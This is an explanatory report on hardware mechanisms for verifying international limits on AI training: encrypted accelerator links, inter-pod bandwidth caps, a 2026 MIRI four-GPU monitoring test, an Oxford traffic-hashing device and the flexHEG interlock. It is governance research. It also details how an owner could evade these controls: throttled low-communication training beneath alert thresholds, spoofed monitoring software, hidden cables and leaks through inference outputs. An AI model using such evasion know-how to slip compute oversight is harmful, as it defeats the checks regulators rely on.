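# Encrypting the links between AI accelerators to limit the size of training clusters

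## The links in a training cluster and what their keys would control

Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs) that exchange data over very fast links. With the usual training methods, the same chips could not train these models over slow links. Some researchers therefore propose using the links to enforce a future international agreement on AI. Hardware on each link would encrypt the traffic, and a chip could join a large cluster only if it received the keys.

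O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and cite one such system that used more than 100,000 H100s. The H100, NVIDIA's 2022 data-center accelerator, is no longer the most advanced, but much of the writing on link encryption still uses its specifications.

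### Why training needs fast links

A neural network is a series of layers, each with a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in repeated steps. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the layers. Each layer computes numbers called activations for those examples and passes them to the next layer. The training software then measures the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. Finally, the software moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

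A large model does not fit on one chip. NVIDIA bases a sales comparison for its current Rubin accelerator on a model with 10 trillion weights, which occupy 20 TB at two bytes each. One Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory and a rack of 72 has 20.7 TB, so the weights alone would nearly fill the rack, leaving little room for gradients or activations.

Engineers divide the work in two ways, usually both at once. One is to split the model, so that different chips hold different layers or different slices of one layer. Activations then have to cross from chip to chip, many times per step where a layer is sliced, and the receiving chip may sit idle until they arrive. The other is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different examples. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This exchange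 happens only once per step, but a full set of gradients for the 10-trillion-weight model is another 20 TB at two bytes per value. Engineers therefore use their fastest links for the traffic within sliced layers and slower ones for averaging gradients.

### From one chip's memory to another rack

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for governance hardware on accelerators, puts the memory bandwidth of an H100 at about 3 TB/s. At that rate, the chip can read one gigabyte of gradients from its memory in about a third of a millisecond.

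The gigabyte first goes to the other GPUs in the same server over NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up link. A scale-up link is the fastest connection between accelerators, within a server or rack. NVIDIA rates NVLink on the H100 at 900 GB/s counting both directions, or 450 GB/s each way, so the transfer takes about 2.2 milliseconds. The eight GPUs in a standard H100 server can then sum their gradients.

The sum also has to reach other servers. It leaves the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and its host processor, network card and storage. PCIe on the H100 carries 128 GB/s, or 64 GB/s each way, according to NVIDIA, so our gigabyte now takes about 16 milliseconds. The network card splits the data into packets and sends them over the scale-out network, the Ethernet or InfiniBand network that joins servers and racks. Switches forward the packets to a network card in another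 rack, and the data crosses PCIe again into the receiving GPU's memory. The network card cannot send data faster than PCIe supplies it, so this transfer cannot exceed 64 GB/s.

Newer systems have the same steps at higher speeds. The table gives bandwidth per GPU, with both directions added together for the links.

| Step | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's own memory | 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
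| NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Scale-out network | at most 0.13 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

The Blackwell Ultra column follows StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, which lists an 800 Gb/s network card. Vendors quote network card speeds in bits and for one direction, so 800 Gb/s is 100 GB/s each way, or 0.2 TB/s for both directions combined. The Rubin column comes from NVIDIA's product page. Many articles still give Rubin 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lowered both figures in September 2026 without an announcement.

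Even after that cut, anyone who wants to encrypt a scale-up link has to keep up with rising data rates. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists 160 GB/s per GPU for the first NVLink generation in 2016, and the rate has grown almost nineteenfold in the ten years since. AMD's competing Helios rack reaches 3.6 TB/s per GPU.

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), written live during a company talk, describes a Rubin GPU with NVLink, a fifth-generation PCIe port, and a third link, NVLink-C2C, to the host processor. A PCIe port of that generation carries 64 GB/s each way, which is too little for Rubin's 225 GB/s each-way share of the scale-out network. Most of the network traffic therefore presumably goes through the host processor over NVLink-C2C, for which NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s. The number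 of links matters as much for encryption as their speed, because a device that guards only NVLink leaves the other two open.

### Key, counter, nonce and tag

In authenticated encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret number called a key. The encryption hides data from anyone without the key and lets the receiver detect any change made in transit. The usual algorithm is AES-GCM. A key used only for a limited time and between chosen endpoints is called a session key.

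AES is a fixed procedure that uses a key to turn any 16-byte block into another block that looks random. In AES-GCM, the sender applies AES to a series of input blocks rather than to the data. Each input block contains a nonce, which is a number used for only one message, and a counter that rises by one for each block. The outputs form a stream of random-looking bits called the keystream. The sender then XORs the data with the keystream, which flips a bit of the data wherever the keystream has a 1. A receiver with the same key and nonce can generate the same keystream and flip those bits back.

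This suits fast links. Petrie and Aarne explain that each block is independent of the others, so many circuits can work in parallel, and that the keystream does not depend on the data, so hardware can prepare it in advance. When the data arrive, only the XOR remains, which adds almost no delay. The circuits must still produce keystream as fast as the link carries data, which is terabytes per second on a link like Rubin's.

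The nonce must never repeat under the same key. Suppose the sender encrypts two messages, P₁ and P₂, with the same keystream K. An eavesdropper who records both ciphertexts can XOR them:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The keystream cancels, leaving the eavesdropper with the XOR of the two messages. If the eavesdropper knows one message, they can compute the other. Petrie and Aarne warn that even one repetition could allow an attacker to infer the secret key. In AES-GCM, the exposed secret is the one used to compute authentication tags, which is enough to forge messages. A module that lost power and restarted its counter from an old value would cause such a repetition, so it needs a fresh session key at every start.

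XOR alone would not protect against tampering. Someone with access to the cable could flip a bit of the ciphertext, which would flip the same bit in the decrypted data. The sender therefore computes an authentication tag, a short number that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. The tag can also cover information that must stay readable, such as the address a switch needs to forward a packet.

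### Four chips, two of them approved

Suppose a state owns four accelerators, A, B, C and D, all connected by cables to one switch. Each accelerator has only one link, which has an encryption module on it. An agreement allows the state a cluster of two. The modules on A and B receive approval, generate session keys and send them to each other, each encrypted with the recipient's public key (a published number that anyone can use to encrypt a message but that can't decrypt it). The modules on C and D receive neither session key.

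The switch can still deliver a packet from A to C because the address is readable. But without A's session key, the module on C can't decrypt the packet or verify its tag, so it drops the packet. Traffic from C to A also fails, because the module on A has no key for C. A and B can train together, and C and D can each compute alone, but the four can't average their gradients even though every cable is in place. If the parties later agreed on a cluster of four, they would release more keys without changing the wiring. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using keys this way to limit how many chips an owner can connect.

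Ordinary encryption keeps a third party out of a conversation between two people who want to communicate, but this scheme has to stop chips A and C from communicating even when their owner wants them to. AES-GCM alone cannot do this, because the owner could switch off encryption on both chips or copy A's key to C. The limit therefore depends on the hardware around the algorithm. The module has to block unencrypted traffic and keep its keys where the owner cannot read them, and the chip must have no other way to send data out. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. In their design, it works inside a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals tampering or disables the device when someone opens it.

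### Where the encryption could sit

An engineer could build the encryption into the accelerator die. Data would never leave the silicon in readable form, so an attacker would have to alter signals inside a chip. Part of the circuitry already exists. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 has AES-GCM hardware for its PCIe traffic. But this approach would be slow, because the accelerator's designer has to do the work and nobody can add it to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier development, counting from the day a manufacturer started work on them. Outsiders would also find it hard to audit a function spread through a proprietary chip.

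A separate module beside the accelerator avoids some of this. Its makers can publish the design, have several parties inspect it, and treat the accelerator as a black box. But the wire between the accelerator and the module carries unencrypted data, so the enclosure has to cover both devices. The module also has to process data as fast as the link carries it, and NVLink carries about seven times as much traffic as the path to the network.

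The network card or the switch is the easiest place to add encryption. Operators can replace cards in existing servers, and Petrie and Aarne point out that modern cards commonly include encryption hardware, at speeds up to 800 Gb/s. They consider the card a promising place for an interlock, though large cloud companies have their own network hardware and would pay to replace it. However, GPUs that share NVLink exchange data without using the card, so the smallest unit a card could separate from the rest is a whole NVLink group, which is 72 GPUs in the large Rubin rack and eight or four in the smaller Rubin systems that NVIDIA also offers. Encrypting in the switch also leaves data on the cable from chip to switch readable, and the owner can plug that cable in elsewhere. Some switches add passing gradients together to reduce traffic, but they cannot do this with encrypted numbers unless they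 hold the keys.

### When the owner is a state

Within one country, a regulator might rely on a cloud provider to report how customers use its chips. But Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no organisation they would all trust with that information about their AI programmes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore require verification to work even against a state determined to conceal its violations. They consider only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so a cluster of four chips would be out of scope.

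Such an owner controls the building and the staff, so it can open a server, attach probes, take a module to a laboratory, and try again with another if that fails. It may also influence the companies that make its chips.

A state that accepts a rival's module on its links also has to worry that the module could copy its model weights or shut down its data centers on command. The inspecting side cannot assume that an accelerator has only the ports listed in its data sheet. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the AI chip. They see an advantage in separate devices that both sides have vetted and that technicians could add to existing chips. However, they expect determined states to be able to circumvent both on-chip features and separate devices until research has advanced substantially.

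Commercial link encryption does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. NVIDIA says that confidential computing, its hardware protection of data in use, now covers the whole Vera Rubin rack. Confidential computing is generally meant to protect a customer's data from the machine's operator. Under a treaty, the customer and the operator may be the same government, which would not want to stop its own chips from communicating.

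How strong the enclosure must be depends on what its owner is prepared to risk. A seal that shows tampering can deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that is ready to break the agreement openly. Against the second kind of state, Petrie and Aarne write, the hardware has to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker gets the keys. They think a nation-state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost would be a real obstacle if the state had to pay it for thousands of accelerators, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters.

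## Bandwidth caps between groups of chips, from proposal to hardware test

An agreement could also leave the links unencrypted and limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Training a large model produces far more traffic between groups than running it for users. A low enough limit might therefore prevent large training runs without affecting most other uses of the chips.

### The Fixed Set and the adjustable cap

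In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, introduced the idea of capping bandwidth between groups of chips, which they called Fixed Set. The manufacturer assembles chips into pods. Chips in a pod have fast links to each other but very little bandwidth to anything outside, so an owner who buys many pods can't usefully combine them for one training run. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists selling chips in fixed sets as one possible way to enforce limits on exported chips.

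O'Gara and colleagues describe the changes the chips would need. Each chip would be authorized in advance to connect only to the other chips in its pod. A hardware root of trust, a protected circuit on which the chip's other security checks depend, would confirm that nobody had altered the connections. The chips would also test themselves and stop working if they detected modified firmware or an extra chip in the pod. O'Gara and colleagues leave the size of the pod and the bandwidth outside it as open research questions.

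Repairs are difficult because a pod that rejects new chips also rejects replacements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's experience training its Llama 3 models. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. Not every failure means a dead chip, but over several years the owner would need a secure way to replace chips in the pod, and an attacker could try to abuse it.

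The adjustable cap replaces the permanent pod with a limit that an authority can change. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip can communicate with only a set number of others, and it checks each one's cryptographic identity before exchanging data. A regulator or another trusted body can raise that number for an owner who has permission for a larger cluster. If it lowers the number, the chips restrict or shut down their connections at the next check. The rules can therefore change without new hardware, but an attacker could get around the limit without opening a server by forging an instruction to raise it.

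Limiting the number of partners each chip has does not by itself limit the size of the cluster. In ring all-reduce, a common way to sum gradients, each chip passes data only to the next one in a circle, so a thousand chips could train together with two partners each. The authority would have to approve closed groups, with no partners across groups. Checking this from inside the network is hard because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it.

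### Tokens against gradients

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during inference little besides tokens has to enter or leave a pod. Two pods that serve different users don't need to exchange anything, whereas pods that train a model together have to average gradients for the whole model.

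Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put numbers on this difference. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, which Meta trained with one copy of the model on every 128 H100s. A training step took 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per value, each group of 128 chips has to send and receive about 810 GB of gradients per step:

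810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

For inference, they start from Meta's measurement that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod of 128. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ≈ 85 KB/s

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Models generate text more slowly than they read it, so outgoing inference traffic is only about 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic. This would hinder training in particular, because a pod has to send out as much gradient data as it takes in.

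Low-communication training needs less bandwidth because groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, so its pods would need only 13.1 MB/s. They propose a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, which would make even such training about 100 times slower. They call this cap illustrative and say the adjustment for low-communication training is a large source of error.

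The proposed cap is only one and a half times their estimate for inference, and inference has become much faster since 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) make a similar estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, using a throughput of up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. The table compares the two estimates, with bandwidth per pod in one direction. The low-communication figure for DeepSeek-R1 applies Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction to the newer estimate.

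| | Llama 3.1 405B, 128 GPUs | DeepSeek-R1, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s |
| Text inference | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |

Ordinary training still needs far more bandwidth than inference. But low-communication training now needs only about nine times as much as inference, down from about 150, and a 125 KB/s cap would cut the newer pod's inference to less than a tenth of its capacity. Better compression of the text could restore much of the gap. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably be compressed to less than one bit each, which would bring the DeepSeek figure below 90 KB/s.

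These estimates also leave out the formatting sent with each token. Cankaya and colleagues note that services that stream answers to customers usually send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of formatting. At 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU, a 72-GPU pod would send nearly 29 MB/s of formatting, which is more than low-communication training needs, so the operator would have to add the formatting outside the pod.

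### A pipeline across pods, and a model that takes 75 days to load

A state could also try to train across capped pods using pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers and the pods exchange activations instead of gradients for the whole model. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that are supposedly running inference but together form one very deep model. If the activations for one token consist of 5,000 16-bit numbers, they occupy 10 KB, so a 125 KB/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Even with a hundredfold allowance for compression and other improvements, the pipeline would process 1,250 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama's training. The safety margin is narrower than for gradients, though, because activations grow more slowly than the total number of weights. Activations could also shrink if model designs change.

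The cap would also hinder honest users, because loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod's memory at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch between about 1 Mb/s and a normal speed such as 400 Gb/s. The operator could select the faster setting for a short window, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could exchange gradients during that window, but 48 hours is about 28,000 of Llama's training steps, and the low-communication experiments they cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges. The window would have to be short because a full set of Llama's gradients crosses a 400 Gb/s link in 16 seconds. As a further precaution, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator first load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust, which would check them before passing them on.

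Unlike the Fixed Set, this equipment could be installed in existing data centers. Inspectors would visit at random and watch the switches and cables through cameras, without seeing the model, its data or the code. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years. The inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections. A 5G phone can reach about 500 Mb/s, far above the cap, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. A state that left the agreement could restore its fast network by changing the equipment back, whereas a Fixed Set's limits are built into the chips.

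A cap between pods does not prevent training within a pod. Pods have to be large enough to run big models efficiently, and the training each one can do grows with every generation of chips. An agreement that fixed the number of chips per pod would therefore allow larger training runs every few years.

### MIRI's test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real hardware under Scher's supervision and published the results on 30 July 2026. They used two servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, NVIDIA's predecessor to the H100. These A100s had no NVLink, so the GPUs within a server communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s each way. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s each way) connected the servers.

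The published experiments measured traffic but did not throttle it. A small program on each server read the traffic counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. The system raised an alert if traffic between the servers exceeded 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) or totaled more than 2 GB in an hour. The first threshold is eight times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second. For steady traffic, the hourly threshold is stricter, because 2 GB in an hour averages less than 0.6 MB/s.

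For the forbidden workload, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, for 400 steps on a public collection of web text. They also trained a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion weights, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The training software divided each model's weights among four GPUs. The GPUs had to collect the missing weights from each other during every pass through the model and then combine their gradients, which kept the network between them busy throughout.

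The permitted workloads tested were a text model, an image generator and a video generator. The load was much lighter than production services handle, with the text and image models receiving one request every two seconds.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training, Llama 3.1 8B | none most of the time, with peaks of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s |
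| Text inference | about 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |

All three kinds of inference stayed below the limit of 1 MB/s once the model was in memory, but loading the model exceeded it. Scher and Thiergart had worried in 2024 that a cap might rule out image and video generation. The test eases this concern only for small installations. The image generator came within a third of the limit on a server with two GPUs, and a pod of 72 working at the same rate per GPU would need tens of megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limit to the work that a cluster does. This would give operators a reason to declare image generation to get a higher limit.

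### Could a patient owner have avoided the alerts?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade detection by training the Llama model again with DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which each server trains alone for many steps before the two average their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. This run would still have triggered the alerts, because each exchange produced a burst more than a hundred times the threshold.

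However, the servers sent those bursts as fast as they could. An owner who knew the thresholds could slow the exchanges down and leave the GPUs idle in the meantime. At just under 2 GB per hour, the same 100 GB would take about 50 hours and trigger neither alert. The test shows only that the system can detect DiLoCo in its ordinary form, not that it can detect an owner who adapts to the rules.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that a 1 MB/s limit keeps forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no training times under that limit. At 1 MB/s, sending the ordinary run's 10 TB would take almost four months, compared with about an hour and a half at the 2 GB/s they measured, so ordinary training would have been impractical. Sending the 100 GB of the low-communication DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours, delaying it by roughly a day. The delay would grow for a larger model,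 since each exchange includes a value for every weight, but the training itself would also take longer.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their system trivially spoofable in this form, because the owner of the servers controls the monitoring software and could make it report anything. They write that an average developer could hide violations from it. The system also monitored only the main network card and PCIe, but a complete system would have to cover every network card and the separate networks that operators use for maintenance. They chose the thresholds partly by looking at the graphs. They say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in individual details, and they recommend tests on newer hardware and deliberate attempts to break the system.

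A more basic reservation is that reinforcement learning, though a form of training, consists mostly of inference, which the cap permits by design. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the weights according to how good the attempts were. Capped pods could generate the attempts and send them as text to one pod that does all the weight updates. That pod would still have to send new weights back to the others, which the cap would slow down, but the regular windows for loading models would allow it. Scher and Thiergart saw a similar problem in 2024 with models that write training data for other models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave a full analysis of reinforcement learning to later work, as they do for LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights and so exchanges much less data.

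A 2026 prototype by Amodo moves the limit out of the server's own software. It caps the bandwidth of individual server trays with DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. This is closer to what a treaty would need, although inspectors would have to trust the DPU.

### Recording traffic at the edge of the data center

Cankaya and colleagues published a different approach in April 2026 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their device would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and keep evidence of everything that passes through. It would not limit the speed of the traffic or the number of chips inside.

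The evidence consists of hashes, which are short values calculated from data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash or work out unknown data from the hash alone. The device hashes the contents of the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors, and both sides record when the hashes arrive. The operator has to store the original data. Later, the inspectors can pick a hash and demand the matching data, which goes to a secure facility without the inspectors reading it. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives the same output, which it would not if the operator had secretly run another model.

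The operator might try to hide information in parts of the traffic that nobody checks. To limit this, the device overwrites free fields in each packet's header with random numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible. Neither side may choose the random numbers alone, so each commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two.

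This design does not require a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters send each party a copy of the light in a fiber, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a chip is free of sabotage by a highly capable adversary. This is a problem for an encryption module, because both sides have to rely on the processor that holds the keys.

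The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. When a facility repeats an AI computation, tiny rounding differences can change the output, so inspectors have to tolerate some deviations. An operator could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is about 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. In this worst case, every GPU is running inference, so none are left for a secret training run, but the operator could still smuggle out a model trained earlier. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software from DeepSeek that does this with supposedly little loss of speed.

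Nobody had built the device when Cankaya and colleagues published the design. Their software simulation processed about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 Gb/s. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning hardware for that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months. They assume that physical monitoring prevents data from leaving the building any other way, and their design does not limit hidden messages coming in.

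### When the owner adds a cable

If an owner lays a fast cable directly between two approved pods, a cap in the networking equipment has no effect because the traffic bypasses that equipment. Inspectors have to find the cable with their cameras or on a visit. MIRI's software would miss the cable if it ran to an unmonitored network card. The Oxford device would record nothing unusual, because the traffic never leaves the building. Its inspectors might discover the violation later, if the owner tried to use a model trained across the two pods outside the building.

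Chips with a Fixed Set or an adjustable cap would check each other's identity before exchanging data. But if the data after the check is unencrypted, the owner could let an approved chip pass the check and then switch the connection to a different chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest repeating the check at random times as a fallback for chips without encryption hardware, though they expect this to be less secure. Authenticated encryption extends the check to every packet, so a chip without the first pod's key can't communicate with that pod even if a cable connects them.

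Keys would determine which chips can communicate, but chips that share a key could exchange data at full speed for any purpose. A rule that permits inference on many thousands of chips but forbids training on them would therefore still need a cap between pods. Encryption could make that cap harder to avoid if the chips in each pod held keys only for each other and for the device that limits their outside traffic. This would cost much more than a cap alone. A cap needs equipment only at the edge of each pod, where text inference produces at most a few megabytes of traffic per second, while encryption within the pod has to keep up with NVLink.

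## The FlexHEG interlock, a module that controls the link keys

To use link keys to control which chips can join a cluster, a device has to store the keys where the chips' owner can't read them and release them only when an outside authority agrees. The most complete published design for such a device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), adds an auditable processor and a tamper-protected enclosure to an accelerator.

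### From checking programs to controlling links

An early version appeared in a short memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. It required that nobody be able to bypass the device, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. It also required that the parties to an agreement be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo proposed a secure processor to check whether a computation complies with the rules, inputs carrying information about what the accelerator is doing, tamper detection that can destroy the chip, and a power source that keeps working when someone unplugs the device.

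The memo had already used the word "interlock" for a different mechanism, in which a program's instructions would have to pass through the secure processor before the accelerator could load them. The processor would control what each chip computes, and would have to determine from code whether a program is allowed. This is hard to do one chip at a time because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, each accelerator in a large job may appear to be doing nothing but standard matrix multiplication. A device that controls links only has to check whether the chip at the other end is on an approved list.

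In April 2025, three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funding agency, developed the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview and credits the original concept to co-author David Dalrymple. The second report is the technical study by Petrie and Aarne. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses agreements between states. The interlock in the technical study controls an accelerator's links instead of its programs. Because it takes part in the key exchange, it also has a reliable record of which chips belong to the cluster.

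The memo's goal was to demonstrate prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use from outside, so it doesn't control the accelerator's links. Amodo's 2026 prototype sits on the network path, but it caps bandwidth.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full development program would cost $10 million to $100 million and include 10 to 40 person-years of work designing an open-source processor block. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. They want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build before 2030. Counting from April 2025, only the fastest schedule would meet that date.

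### The processor and four places for the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small computer that stores the device's private key, checks signatures and decides which session keys to use. It also needs a reliable clock, so that approvals can expire, and a secure random number generator. The session keys come from the random numbers, so an owner who could predict those numbers could calculate the keys and load them into unapproved chips without opening an enclosure. A possible precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened it.

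To make hidden flaws harder to plant, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. The makers could also use FPGAs, chips that can be configured after manufacture, since their regular structure is easier to inspect. A third option is to install processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority result.

They consider four places for the interlock:

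- **A block of circuits on the accelerator die.** This has the advantages and delays of any encryption built into the die, and space is tight.
- **A chiplet, which is a small separate chip, next to the die.** Other companies could inspect its design more easily, but it would still compete for space with components that have to be close to the accelerator.
- **Part of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).** All leading accelerators use this memory, and it varies less between them than many other components do. However, current HBM has little or no programmable computing capacity, although Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add it.
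- **A separate component that works as a network relay or switch.** It would have the least data to process.

An interlock on an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be well placed to inspect computations, but it might not be able to control the links, because the accelerator can send newly computed numbers to another chip without first storing them in its own HBM. The interlock would also have to handle the heaviest traffic.

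Each new generation of accelerators would probably need a faster interlock. Petrie and Aarne would therefore prefer to leave most of the data path to ordinary hardware and give the guarantee processor access to a buffer and control over the encryption engine. A simpler version would only read the buffer. It could record what the accelerator sends, but without encryption it couldn't stop an unapproved chip from reading the data.

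### Forming a cluster in seven steps

In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne call encrypted cluster formation, a node is an accelerator, or a group of them, with its own guarantee processor. The steps are as follows.

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists the device ID of every node and shows which nodes may send data to which others. Each direction counts separately, so permission for A to send to B does not let B reply.
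2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the nodes to which it has to send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version, it sends the list to an outside authority, which returns the keys with a signed approval certificate. The certificate can include a time limit or a bandwidth limit. In the other version, the processor looks the keys up in a local table, which would usually come from the manufacturer.
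4. The processor generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with each receiver's public key and sends each receiver its copy.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the approved session keys into the engines on their incoming paths and can now decrypt the data.

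Only the version with an outside authority can limit the cluster's size. The version with a local table protects the traffic from eavesdroppers, but the owner can connect any devices in the table. Withholding public keys wouldn't be enough either, since the owner could find them elsewhere. The limit depends on the certificate, so a treaty would have to make the check in step 6 compulsory, and the firmware would have to reject any graph without a certificate.

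The number of key exchanges depends on the graph. If 10,000 nodes all communicate directly, each has to encrypt its session key for 9,999 receivers:

10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000 encrypted keys

If each encrypted key is a kilobyte, each of the 10,000 nodes sends about 10 MB, which is very little for these links. The computation takes longer. A processor that managed 1,000 public-key operations per second would need about 10 seconds to encrypt its node's key for every other node and another 10 to decrypt the keys it received. The node would then have to store 9,999 keys of 32 bytes each, or 320 KB, where the encryption engine could find the right one for every packet without slowing the link. If the nodes communicated in a ring, each would send its key to one neighbor, and the whole cluster would need only 10,000 encrypted keys. Petrie and Aarne expect the public-key work to become significant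 only in very large clusters with direct links between all nodes, and say that a central approval service would reduce it.

Removing a node takes many more encryptions than adding one. A new node has to exchange keys with 10,000 others, which takes 20,000 encryptions. But a node that leaves still has the other nodes' session keys, so the remaining nodes all have to generate new ones, which takes another 100 million encryptions.

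### A request for 200 more nodes

Suppose an agreement limits a state to clusters of at most 1,000 nodes. The state has one approved cluster of that size and wants to add 200 nodes. The cluster's operator declares a new graph in which all 1,200 nodes communicate directly, and the guarantee processors send their lists to the authority. The authority counts 1,200 device IDs and rejects the graph.

The original cluster can keep running, because its certificates still cover the 999 receivers on each node's old list. The operator can find the new nodes' public keys, but can't add their IDs to an old certificate without invalidating the authority's signature, so the original cluster's processors don't send their session keys to the new nodes. The new nodes can't send data to the original nodes either, because the original nodes aren't approved to load the new nodes' keys.

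The operator might next request a separate cluster for the 200 nodes, which is well within the limit. Once that cluster is running, the operator might ask for a single link in each direction between the two clusters. Even one link that carries 64 GB/s each way could transfer the 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B in about 13 seconds. The authority therefore has to count all the nodes that approved links connect, whether directly or through other nodes. The total is again 1,200, so the authority refuses this request too.

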